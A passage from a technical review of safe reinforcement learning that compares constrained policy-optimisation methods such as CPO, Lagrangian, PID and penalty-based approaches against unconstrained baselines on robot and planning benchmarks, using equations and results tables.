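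Let θ be the policy's parameters, Δθ the change in one update, and g(θ) = J_C − d as before. RL-SGF picks the change that most improves the estimated return, with a charge for large steps, subject to

$$\alpha h\, g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\Delta\theta + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where h is a step size and α sets how fast the policy may approach the limit. The proof is short. If the slope of g changes no faster than some rate L, then

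$$g(\theta+\Delta\theta) \le g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\Delta\theta + \frac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2.$$

If a policy is safe, g(θ) is zero or negative, so multiplying it by αh, which is less than 1, can't lower it. If h is also below 1/L, the squared term in the constraint is at least as large as the one in this inequality. The left side of the constraint is then at least as large as the new policy's g, so the new policy is safe whenever the left side is at or below zero. CPO's linear estimate of the cost has no squared term to cover its error.

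The product αh also sets how much of the remaining margin one update may use. With a cost of 15, a limit of 25 and αh = 0.5, the predicted cost may rise by at most 5.

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on two small navigation tasks, each with five obstacles on a flat square. In one task, a point can move in any direction. In the other, a robot can only drive forwards and turn. The policies were weighted sums of fixed functions instead of neural networks. The comparison included CPO and a primal-dual method, which is another name for a Lagrangian method, with two starting values of λ. Over five seeds, the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit was:

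| Method | Point | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starting at 0 | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Primal-dual, λ starting at 4 | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

The starting value of λ made a very large difference to the primal-dual method. If λ starts below the value it needs to reach, only constraint violations can raise it. CPO was almost as safe as RL-SGF, but RL-SGF had a clearly better return on the robot task. Neither task included an unconstrained baseline.

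A policy that counts as "safe" here can also enter obstacles, because the constraint lets steps spent well away from obstacles offset steps spent inside one. Ignoring discounting, such a policy could spend an average of about half a step per 50-step episode inside an obstacle on the point task, and about two and a half on the robot task. Mestres and colleagues give a bound on the probability of a collision. With their settings, it guarantees only about a 50% chance of a collision-free episode for the point and gives no guarantee for the robot.

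C-TRPO, a variant of TRPO, builds the margin into the trust region itself. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe how it adds a second distance to the KL divergence that TRPO limits. Let b = d − J_C be the current policy's remaining cost budget, and a the predicted rise in cost. The added distance is

$$D_B = \frac{b-a}{b} - \log\!\Big(\frac{b-a}{b}\Big) - 1.$$

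This value depends only on the share of the budget that the update would use. It is 0.19 for half the budget and 1.4 for 90 per cent, and it grows without bound as the share approaches 100 per cent. Since the trust region has a fixed size, every update must leave part of the budget unused, and the policy approaches the limit in ever smaller steps. In optimisation, this route is called the central path.

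The successor, C3PO, approximates this with ordinary PPO and a penalty that starts when the predicted rise in cost exceeds a small fraction w of the remaining budget. With w = 0.05, the value Milosevic and colleagues used, a policy with a cost of 15 and a limit of 25 is penalized for any predicted rise above 0.5. If the cost is already 35, the penalty applies until the update is predicted to lower it by 10. Unlike C-TRPO's distance, the penalty is defined both above and below the limit.

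### Why provably safe methods still violate

RL-SGF's proof uses the true cost and its slope, but the program has to estimate both from a finite number of episodes. To isolate this source of error, Mestres and colleagues varied the number of episodes per update on the point task. With 10 episodes, just under 0.4 per cent of the policies during training were classed as unsafe, and with 400 none were. Estimation error therefore explains the few violations on this task, where training started from a safe policy. Some of the policies classed as unsafe may have been safe, since the classification relied on the same noisy estimates.

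The theorem does cover estimated quantities, but only with far more episodes than any experiment used. Once the updates become small, it requires more than 200,000 episodes per update on the point task to guarantee a 90 per cent chance that the next policy is safe. The main experiment used 100. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bound may be conservative, and the results support this. But with so few episodes, the theorem does not guarantee the safety they observed.

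On the robot task, it was difficult to build a safe starting policy that did more than stand still, so Mestres and colleagues started from random parameters, which usually gave an unsafe policy. Their main guarantee does not apply until the policy is safe, and a weaker one covers the next update only if the violation is small. RL-SGF and CPO both recovered much faster than the primal-dual method. C-TRPO's usual update also does not work from an unsafe policy, because its added distance has no finite value once the budget is used up. It then has to ignore the reward and reduce the cost until the policy is back inside the limit.

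Approximations matter more with neural networks. Milosevic and colleagues trained C3PO, C-TRPO and several other methods for 10 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. They claim "strict feasibility during training" for C3PO in their introduction, but report feasibility for most iterations in their results. Their cost figures are from the end of training, but a method that stays within the limit throughout training should also be within it at the end. C3PO exceeded the limit on two tasks, with an average cost of 53 on a button-pressing task and 38 on the Goal task. C-TRPO also exceeded it on two tasks, PPO with PID on three, PPO-Lagrangian on four and CPO on five, in some cases by less than 1.

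CPO's theorem allows some violation of the constraint, so those results don't contradict it. C3PO is equivalent to C-TRPO's kind of update only if the penalty is large enough and the estimates are accurate. A fixed penalty schedule doesn't ensure that the penalty is large enough. The experiments can't show which of these two conditions failed on the Goal task.

Ma and colleagues address the same problem with CAP, a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict a policy's cost. CAP adds a penalty to this prediction wherever the model is uncertain, so a policy must look safe even after allowing for model error. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes every policy during training safe with high probability. However, they concede that this penalty can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint. In practice, they use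 κ/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, and raise or lower κ according to the measured cost.

This version never violated the constraint in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each with 30 rounds of training. Without the penalty, the same method violated the constraint more often than any other version. This is good evidence for an adaptive penalty, but it doesn't test the theorem, which requires a different penalty.

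For the running robot and the racing car, CAP replaces the count n with a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, and the proof no longer applies. On HalfCheetah, CAP violated the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes and finished with about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian did after 1,000. CAP had fewer violations partly because it trained for fewer episodes, but its violation rate was also lower, at 1.7 per cent against 10.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the racing task the limit was zero, and an agent that has never driven has to skid before it can learn what causes skidding. CAP violated that limit in 93 of 200 episodes, compared with 196 of 200 for unconstrained PPO.

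## Are the trained policies safer than the unconstrained baseline, and what do they give up?

A method can exceed the cost limit during training and still end with a safe policy, and the final policy is the one people deploy. Benchmark studies therefore compare each trained policy's cost and return with those of the unconstrained baseline.

### Safety Gym and the surprise about CPO

Ray and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2019, using Safety Gym. Its 18 settings with constraints combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of unsafe objects. The Point robot turns and drives on a flat floor, the Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Besides Goal, the tasks are Button, where the robot presses a series of buttons while avoiding the wrong ones, and Push, where it pushes a box to a target.

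The table gives averages over all 18 settings, with three seeds each, as fractions of unconstrained PPO's results. A violation of 0.03 means that a policy's excess over the limit was 3 per cent of PPO's.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
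| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Both Lagrangian methods removed at least 97 per cent of their baseline's excess cost, but PPO-Lagrangian kept only 24 per cent of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian kept only about 30 per cent of TRPO's. The loss grew with difficulty, with PPO-Lagrangian keeping 35 per cent of PPO's return where unsafe objects were sparse and 13 per cent where they were dense.

PPO and TRPO both learned to control the Doggo robot, but PPO-Lagrangian's average return with it was zero, so PPO-Lagrangian's low cost there is not evidence of safe walking. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it, so a Doggo that stands still in a safe spot ranks above one that does the task with a cost of 26.

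CPO kept about 72 per cent of TRPO's return but removed only about half of its excess cost. This was surprising because CPO has a theoretical guarantee for every update, which the Lagrangian methods lack. Achiam and colleagues had reported the opposite result in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and Achiam also co-authored the Safety Gym study.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that their tasks were harder than those used earlier. They also left out the safety margin used in the 2017 experiments. The Safety Gym result is therefore a fair test of CPO's update, but not of the full system that performed well in 2017.

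### CRAX

The newer evidence from Tomilin and colleagues is much stronger. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 settings in total. They trained each method for 500 million steps on ten seeds with a cost limit of 25, then tested the final policies over 128 episodes.

The Goal, Push and Circle tasks use a simple Point robot, which in Circle must orbit a point without leaving the arena. A humanoid runs under a speed limit in Velocity and moves forward under a low ceiling in Height. In the other three tasks, a two-legged walker steps around hazards (Pathway), a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the ground (Lift), and a robot arm reaches for a target between hazards (Reach). Higher levels tighten the constraint or add hazards. For example, the spider must keep two feet raised at Level 1 and four at Level 3.

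The comparison includes PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, and two methods from earlier sections, FOCOPS and CRPO. FOCOPS fits the neural network to an improved policy within the limit, and CRPO switches between raising the return and cutting the cost. The comparison also includes P3O, which subtracts a penalty for breaking the limit from PPO's objective. CRAX multiplies the weight of P3O's penalty by 1.1 when the policy exceeds the limit and by 0.9 when it does not.

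A further method, PPOSauté, shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains. The table gives the number of settings in which each method's average cost was below 25, and the number in which it had the highest return of all methods below 25. The one setting missing from the last column went to the penalised baseline, which the next section covers.

| Method | Settings within the limit | Highest return within the limit |
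|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 3 of 24 (12%) | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 of 24 (96%) | 2 |
| PPO with PID | 19 of 24 (79%) | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 of 24 (83%) | 6 |
| P3O | 17 of 24 (71%) | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 of 24 (58%) | 3 |

The gap between PPO and most of the constrained methods is large, but the differences among the constrained methods are partly due to the strict pass mark. A method that steers its cost towards 25 often ends slightly above it. For instance, all five of the PID version's failures had costs between 25 and 26.5. If a cost of up to 27 counted as a pass, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version would pass in all 24 settings, FOCOPS in 23, and P3O and CRPO in 21 each. PPO would still pass in only three.

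The Goal episode described earlier, in which CRPO reached almost as many goals as PPO, is a single episode at the easiest level. CRPO's average return at this level was also close to PPO's, at 33.2 against 36.6, and its average cost was much lower, at 24.8 against 100.4. At Level 3, however, CRPO's return was less than half of PPO's, at 12.1 against 25.7, and its cost of 25.9 was still just over the limit.

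### How unconstrained PPO can win

PPO can outperform the constrained methods when its cost happens to stay below 25 without a constraint. It did so on Height at Level 1, where the ceiling is highest, with a cost of 20.2 and a return of 5,230. The best constrained method in the table, PPOSauté, had a return of 4,848, while PPO-Lagrangian had 2,793 and P3O had 2,329.

A constrained method can earn a low return because the safety limit rules out every policy that earns more, or because the method learns poorly. Here the cause must be how PPO-Lagrangian learned, because PPO found a policy within the limit that earned 5,230, and PPO-Lagrangian earned a little over half of that. SAC-Lagrangian reached 4,988 on the same task within the same limit, so a Lagrangian method can come close to PPO's return.

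The loss is odd because PPO-Lagrangian is identical to PPO while λ is zero. In CRAX, λ starts at zero and should have stayed there, since the average cost never exceeded the limit of 25 during training. One possible explanation is that the program updates λ using a per-step limit of 0.025 (25 divided by the episode length of 1,000). A humanoid that falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 5 averages 0.05 per step, which could raise λ even though the total is well below 25.

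PPO's other win was on Pathway at Level 2, where it had a cost of 21.8 and a reward of 10,434, compared with a reward of 7,461 for the best constrained method.

### Safe policies that do very little

A low cost can also mean that the robot has not learned the task. FOCOPS met the limit in 20 settings, but in ten of them its return was less than 11 per cent of PPO's. Nine of those ten were on the Pathway, Velocity and Lift tasks. At Level 1 of Lift, its return was 0.4, compared with 16.8 for PPO. However, it did very well at navigation and came first on Push at all three levels.

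The count of wins hides the same problem. At Level 3 of Lift, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other method within the cost limit scored about zero. PPO had a return of 15.6, with a cost of 136. The experiment doesn't show whether any policy could walk properly within the limit at this level, so the low returns could be due to the task or the training.

### Why the safest method seldom earns the most

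PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit more often than any other method but had the best return in only two settings. One reason is that it sometimes stayed far below the limit. On Goal at Level 2, it had a cost of 7.3 and a return of 16.7, while FOCOPS had a cost of 24.6, just under the limit, and a return of 73.3.

But unused budget can't be the whole explanation. On Reach at Level 3, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS had almost the same cost (23.1 and 24.2), yet PPO-Lagrangian's reward was only 18.5, compared with 125.4 for FOCOPS.

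As in Safety Gym, the loss of return grew with difficulty. Averaged over the eight tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned 69 per cent of PPO's return at Level 1, 41 per cent at Level 2 and 24 per cent at Level 3. Safety probably does require giving up more return at harder levels, since more hazards force longer detours. Harder levels also make learning harder, because an untrained robot runs into hazards before it has learned to earn reward, and the constraint then discourages it from exploring.

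Tomilin and colleagues tested two remedies at Level 3. In the first, they trained an ordinary PPO policy for half of the steps and then switched to a constrained method. On Pathway, this gave better returns than training with the constraint from the start, and costs came closer to the limit, so direct training had missed a better policy within the limit. On Reach, however, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after the switch, and on Goal the switch brought no improvement.

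The other remedy was to train on Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. This improved returns on Pathway and Height, and on Reach for most methods, but again not on Goal. Better training can therefore recover some of the lost return, though neither remedy worked on every task.

The cost limit also affects how much return is lost. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A designer who tightens a limit as a precaution may therefore lose more return than the previous tightening would suggest.

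Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training at Level 1 for P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. P3O, the method with the most wins, had the largest total on every task except Circle. On Velocity, it exceeded the cost limit by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training, so its average cost was more than double the limit. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but these violations would make it a poor choice for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

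### Learning from camera images

All of these results come from agents that receive exact measurements, such as joint positions and distances to nearby hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it.

No method, including unconstrained PPO, learned a useful policy from images on five of the eight tasks, so the comparison covers only Goal, Push and Circle at Level 1. Every method earned less reward with the onboard camera than with exact measurements, and even less with the outside camera. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera.

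PPO's return fell too, so the constraint can't explain all of the loss. The constrained methods also had more trouble meeting the limit, especially with the outside camera, so they gave up return without reliably getting the safety meant to justify it. This matters for real robots, which often rely on cameras and rarely have perfect information about where the hazards are.

### Other robots and other kinds of task

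Older evidence from a wider range of robots shows a similar trade-off. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven constrained methods on robots that included arms, a drone and a humanoid. They built every method on TRPO, used the same network size throughout, and included plain TRPO as the unconstrained baseline.

The constrained methods generally reduced cost, but they rarely eliminated violations even though their cost limit was zero. In a closer comparison of four settings, Lagrangian methods were the safest but gave up a lot of reward on complex robots. CPO and a related method kept their reward close to TRPO's but were less safe on those robots. Ray and colleagues found the same split.

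The third group of methods in GUARD corrects each action before the robot carries it out. GUARD's overview describes these methods as better at reducing cost, but its closer comparison describes them as the least safe group. The difference may come from the choice of robots, because the corrections worked well on simple robots and poorly on complex ones.

GUARD's reward scores also can't show whether a method earned more reward than TRPO, because Zhao and colleagues divide each method's reward by TRPO's and cap the result at 1. When they replaced fixed hazards with ones that chase the robot, most methods' costs fell relative to TRPO's, which they interpreted as a sign of safer learning. But TRPO's own cost rose sharply, so a method's relative cost could fall even if its policy hit more hazards than before.

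*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests eight constrained methods on industrial planning tasks rather than robots, such as deciding which power stations to run each hour or how to blend raw materials into products that meet a specification. It includes no unconstrained baseline, so its results can't show whether the constraints made the policies safer.

SafeOR-Gym has a reference point that the robot benchmarks lack. An optimisation program can solve its planning problems exactly, which gives the highest return possible with every constraint satisfied. This return already reflects any loss from satisfying the constraints, so a learned policy that falls short of it does so because of poor learning. The comparison is demanding because the program has a complete description of the problem, while the agent has to learn by trial and error.

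Ramanujam and colleagues count a problem as solved if the return is within 35 per cent of the optimum and the cost is below 25. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in five of the eight case studies in the main comparison, more than any other method, and solved three of them. No method solved the blending problem or the two production-scheduling problems. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that these three are hard because a small change in an action can suddenly make a plan infeasible, for instance by assigning a job to a machine that is already busy. Methods that improve a policy in small steps work poorly when feasibility changes this abruptly.

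### Lower cost, but seldom equal return

There is strong evidence that constrained methods lower the final cost. CRAX allows 120 comparisons between PPO and five constrained methods (PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO), and the constrained method had the lower cost in 118 of them. Both exceptions were on Pathway at Level 1, where PPO was already within the cost limit.

The finding also holds for a different learning algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC with SAC-Lagrangian on four Level 1 tasks. On every task, SAC exceeded the limit and SAC-Lagrangian stayed within it.

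A safety mechanism doesn't guarantee lower cost than the unconstrained baseline. PPOSauté had a higher cost than PPO in six of the 24 settings. It did well on Reach and Pathway but otherwise behaved much like PPO, so the evidence supports particular safe methods rather than all of them.

In the same 120 comparisons, the constrained method earned a higher return than PPO in only eight, and in three of those eight it exceeded the cost limit. The claim that constrained methods match or beat the baseline's return therefore has little support.

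Five of the eight were on Goal, where some of the gains look large. At Level 2, FOCOPS earned 73.3 and P3O 64.1, compared with 30.0 for PPO. At least part of this gain probably reflects a weak PPO run, because PPOSauté also earned twice PPO's return (61.3) with a higher cost (127, compared with PPO's 97). The constraint may also have helped the robot learn, perhaps by keeping it away from the solid obstacles that first appear at this level, but a better unconstrained policy might have removed the advantage.

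In a few settings, the constrained policies were safer with almost no loss of reward. On Push at Level 1, FOCOPS had a reward of 64.3 and a cost of 24, while PPO had a reward of 64.5 and a cost of 228. At Level 2, where the target moves, FOCOPS still met the cost limit, but its reward was 26 per cent lower than PPO's.

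## Does a constrained method beat the ordinary algorithm with a cost penalty?

The penalised baseline is a harder test than unconstrained PPO because it trains on r − λc and so uses the same cost signal as the constrained method. It also requires changing only the reward, not the algorithm. If it achieves the same return at the same cost, the constrained method's only contribution is a way of choosing λ.

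A large comparison by Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner. The clearest advantage of constrained methods is that they adjust λ within a single training run, while the penalised baseline needs a new run for every value of λ the experimenter tries.

### Why both problems have the same optimal value

For a fixed λ, the best achievable penalised score is

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\ \big[\,J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

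The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest score here is also optimal for the penalised baseline.

A policy within the limit has J_C − d at or below zero, so the λ term never lowers its score. For every λ, g(λ) is therefore at least as large as the highest return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises g, written λ*. The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the highest return within the limit. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and others that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning. The penalised problem at λ* therefore has the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

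The earlier two-route example shows this. The fast route has a return of 30 and a cost of 50, the slow route has a return of 20 and no cost, and the cost limit is 25. The fast route scores 30 − 25λ and the slow one scores 20 + 25λ. The higher of these two scores is lowest at λ = 0.2, where both equal 25. The best policy within the limit, which takes each route half the time, also has a return of 25, so the gap is zero.

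### Why a fixed λ can still miss the limit

At λ = 0.2, both routes and every mixture of them have a penalised return of 20. Training the penalised baseline could therefore end with the right policy, the coin toss, but it could just as well end with the fast route, whose cost is twice the limit, or the slow route, which uses none of the allowed cost. Any other λ favours one route outright, so no fixed λ singles out the coin toss.

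The same problem can occur on a real task. The penalised optimum lies where the slope of the Pareto frontier equals λ, so that one more unit of cost would add λ units of return. Where the frontier is curved, each λ corresponds to one point, but along a straight stretch all the points tie when λ equals the slope, and a tiny change in λ can move the policy from one end to the other.

### Twenty-five penalties on eight tasks

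Spoor and colleagues measured these frontiers on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a Point robot must avoid certain objects or areas. In the four velocity tasks, simulated runners called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant move forward as fast as they can under a speed limit. The study first appeared in October 2025, and the results here come from its March 2026 revision.

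For each task, the study trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per value. It averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training to draw the frontier, then used the resulting curves to estimate λ* for two cost limits per task. At each limit, it compared three ways of setting λ: fixing it at λ*, adjusting it with PPO-Lagrangian's ordinary gradient update, and adjusting it with the PID update. Each of these also used ten seeds, bringing the total to 2,480 runs.

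The frontier between return and cost had a very different shape on each task. On Circle, return rose steeply with cost up to about 20 and little after that. On Button, it rose at a roughly constant rate. On Hopper, it rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and steeply again beyond that.

The estimates of λ* varied just as much. On Goal, λ* was 2.31 for a limit of 25 and 4.67 for a limit of 10. Over all tasks and limits, it ranged from 0.07 to 7.95, so a value that suits one task is little help in choosing one for another.

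Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost term during training so that, at λ = 1, cost and return have equal influence on each policy update. The effective weight on a unit of cost can therefore change during training even when λ is fixed, which makes their baseline somewhat more adaptive than the plain penalty r − λc.

The table gives the average return for each method, with the average cost in brackets.

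| Task | Limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient update | PID update | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | Fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 5.80 (8.49) | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.34 (27.47) | Gradient |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) | None |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | Gradient |
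| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) | PID |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | Gradient |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) | Gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) | Gradient |
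| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) | Gradient |

The gradient update won in seven of the 16 settings, PID in six and the fixed λ* in two. The gradient update also met the limit most often, in 12 settings, compared with nine each for the other two. Much of the fixed penalty's shortfall comes from counting any cost above the limit as a failure. On Goal with a limit of 25, for example, the fixed λ* failed with a cost of 25.5. If a cost up to 8 per cent above the limit counted as a pass (27 for a limit of 25), the gradient update would win six settings, and PID and the fixed λ* five each.

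Many of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between seeds. On Goal with a cost limit of 10, the gradient update had a return of 6.62 and the fixed λ* had 5.80, both with standard deviations of about 3. PID's return of 22.34 was far higher, but its cost was nearly three times the limit.

The fixed λ* did worse on the velocity tasks mainly because it missed the intended cost. At a limit of 25, its average cost was only between 0.5 and 6.3. On Walker2d, its return was 15 per cent below that of the gradient update. On Ant, its average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that a few seeds failed very badly. At a limit of 400, the fixed λ* had the highest return on all four velocity tasks, but it exceeded the limit on three of them, by 3 per cent on Walker2d, 7 per cent on Hopper and 27 per cent on Ant.

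### Why the winner changes with the limit

The best method differed between the two limits on every task except Walker2d. Spoor and colleagues attribute such changes to the slope of the frontier. A cautious method that ends below the limit does badly where the frontier is steep and well where it is flat.

Changing the limit also changes the λ that a method has to reach, and some update rules reach it faster than others. In this study, λ started at 1 and the PID rule had very small weights. If the robot exceeds the limit by 20, the integral part of the PID rule adds 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002 to λ at each update. With one update per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, which would add 3.5 in total. The gradient rule, with η = 0.035, would add 0.7 in a single update. Goal with a limit of 10 needs a λ of about 4.67, so PID's λ may still have been rising when training ended. This would explain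 why PID's cost on Goal was about the same at limits of 10 and 25.

### Who pays for the search?

One objection to the fixed λ* is the computation needed to find it. The sweep took 250 runs per task, or about 5,750 processor-core hours at the 23 hours per run that Spoor and colleagues report, compared with about 230 hours for ten runs of PPO-Lagrangian.

A practitioner could find a suitable λ with fewer runs than a full sweep. Average cost fell steadily as λ rose, so one could start in the middle of the range and discard half of it after each run. If the results had no noise, five runs would narrow 25 values to one. But results varied widely between seeds, so a real search would need several runs at each step. A full sweep has the advantage of covering every cost limit at once, while PPO-Lagrangian needs new training whenever the limit changes.

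Automatic updates also have settings to tune, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID weights, with the derivative term switched off, which they acknowledge as a limitation. PID's result on Goal may reflect poor tuning. The study also tuned the methods unequally, searching over values for the fixed penalty but not over settings for the automatic updates.

The search may also need to be repeated for each learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle with 15 values of λ and five seeds, SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's and a worse trade-off.

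### A penalty without a search

CRAX includes a baseline with an untuned penalty, PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward and so fixes λ at 1 on every task. PPOCost met the cost limit in 12 of the 24 settings, compared with 23 for PPO-Lagrangian. It met the limit on seven of the eight tasks at Level 1, but on only three at Level 2 and two at Level 3.

The same penalty weight was too low on some tasks and unnecessarily high on others. On Push at Level 1, PPOCost had a cost of 151, six times the limit of 25. On Velocity at the same level, its cost was 1.0, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 12 and earned 10 per cent more return. Tomilin and colleagues varied the safety settings of five constrained methods in separate tests but did not vary PPOCost's weight. Its 50 per cent therefore reflects one arbitrary penalty, which is a much weaker baseline than the best fixed penalty for each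 task.

Even so, PPOCost had a higher return and a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian in four settings: Circle at Levels 1 and 2, Pathway at Level 3 and Velocity at Level 3. On Circle at Level 2, PPOCost had a return of 82.8 and a cost of 9.3, compared with 64.5 and 24.2 for PPO-Lagrangian. The cost limit can't explain PPO-Lagrangian's lower return there, because the same base algorithm with a fixed weight on cost found a better policy well below the limit.

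PPOCost also had one outright win, on Pathway at Level 3. Its return of 4,303 was about twice that of the next best method within the limit.

### Choosing the penalty by a rule

A rule for setting the penalty can replace the search more easily when no violation is acceptable, because in theory any large enough penalty then works, whereas a cost limit of 25 requires a particular penalty.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must be. It assumes that an agent entering an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within n steps, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After the unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for n steps and −C from then on. A safe action lets it collect at least r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted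 sums shows that the safe action is always better if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{n}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough to make the optimal policy take only safe actions if disaster follows an unsafe action within 10 steps. If disaster can take 100 steps, a penalty of about 1.7 is enough. The penalty grows with the delay because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties. A trained network may still not find the optimal policy.

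*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the agent calculates the penalty during training. Most learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there. The agent records the lowest and highest estimates so far and uses their difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. If the estimates range from −3 to 8, the penalty is 11. The rule works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. According to the paper, agents that use it learn safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

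*ROSARL*, an earlier paper by the same five researchers (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), gives a theoretical basis for the rule in tasks where an unsafe event ends the episode. To set the penalty, they multiply the gap between the largest and smallest reward per step by the longest expected length of an episode, which bounds how much return an agent could gain by taking a risk. They then divide this bound by the environment's "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. If a safer policy lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point, the penalty has to be 100 times the bound to make that policy worthwhile.

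They prove that, with any penalty above this size, the optimal policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending. They also state in the theorem that any smaller penalty fails, but in their four-state example a smaller one still produced safe policies in some cases. The practical rule sets controllability to 1, which is correct only if actions have predictable results and a safe ending is possible.

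The main experiment used a version of Safety Gym's Goal task in which touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. It compared TRPO using the penalty rule with plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO over ten seeds, with a cost limit of zero for the constrained methods. The three alternatives earned high returns but collided often, while TRPO with the penalty rule collided far less and earned a lower return. A penalty can therefore make an agent safer than a constrained method does, but this result shows a different trade-off between return and safety rather than an improvement in both.

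The rule also doesn't apply to the ordinary Goal task, where the robot may spend 25 steps in hazards and continue. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their approach covers only unsafe events that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad.

### Penalising only the excess

An ordinary penalty reduces the reward for every unit of cost, even cost within the limit. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding the accumulated cost to the state and penalising only trajectories that break the constraint. In the simplest case, with a cost limit of 25 per episode, an episode with 20 unsafe steps would receive no penalty.

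Jiang and colleagues also state that raising their penalty guarantees a feasible policy, and that standard Lagrangian methods lack this property. They report better results than leading methods on several benchmarks and for several types of constraint, including limits on expected cost and on the worst outcomes.

A method that guarantees feasibility can still get a poor return if its penalty is large. PPOSauté, the CRAX method that shows the agent its remaining cost budget, also applies a penalty once the budget runs out. Tomilin and colleagues varied that penalty, using three seeds. On Goal at Level 1, raising it from 1 to 20 cut the cost from 94 to 12, but the return dropped from 35 to −11. Part of the drop may come from counting the penalty in the return, because the return on Reach fell to −135 even though the ordinary reward there should never be negative.

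### The case for a learned multiplier

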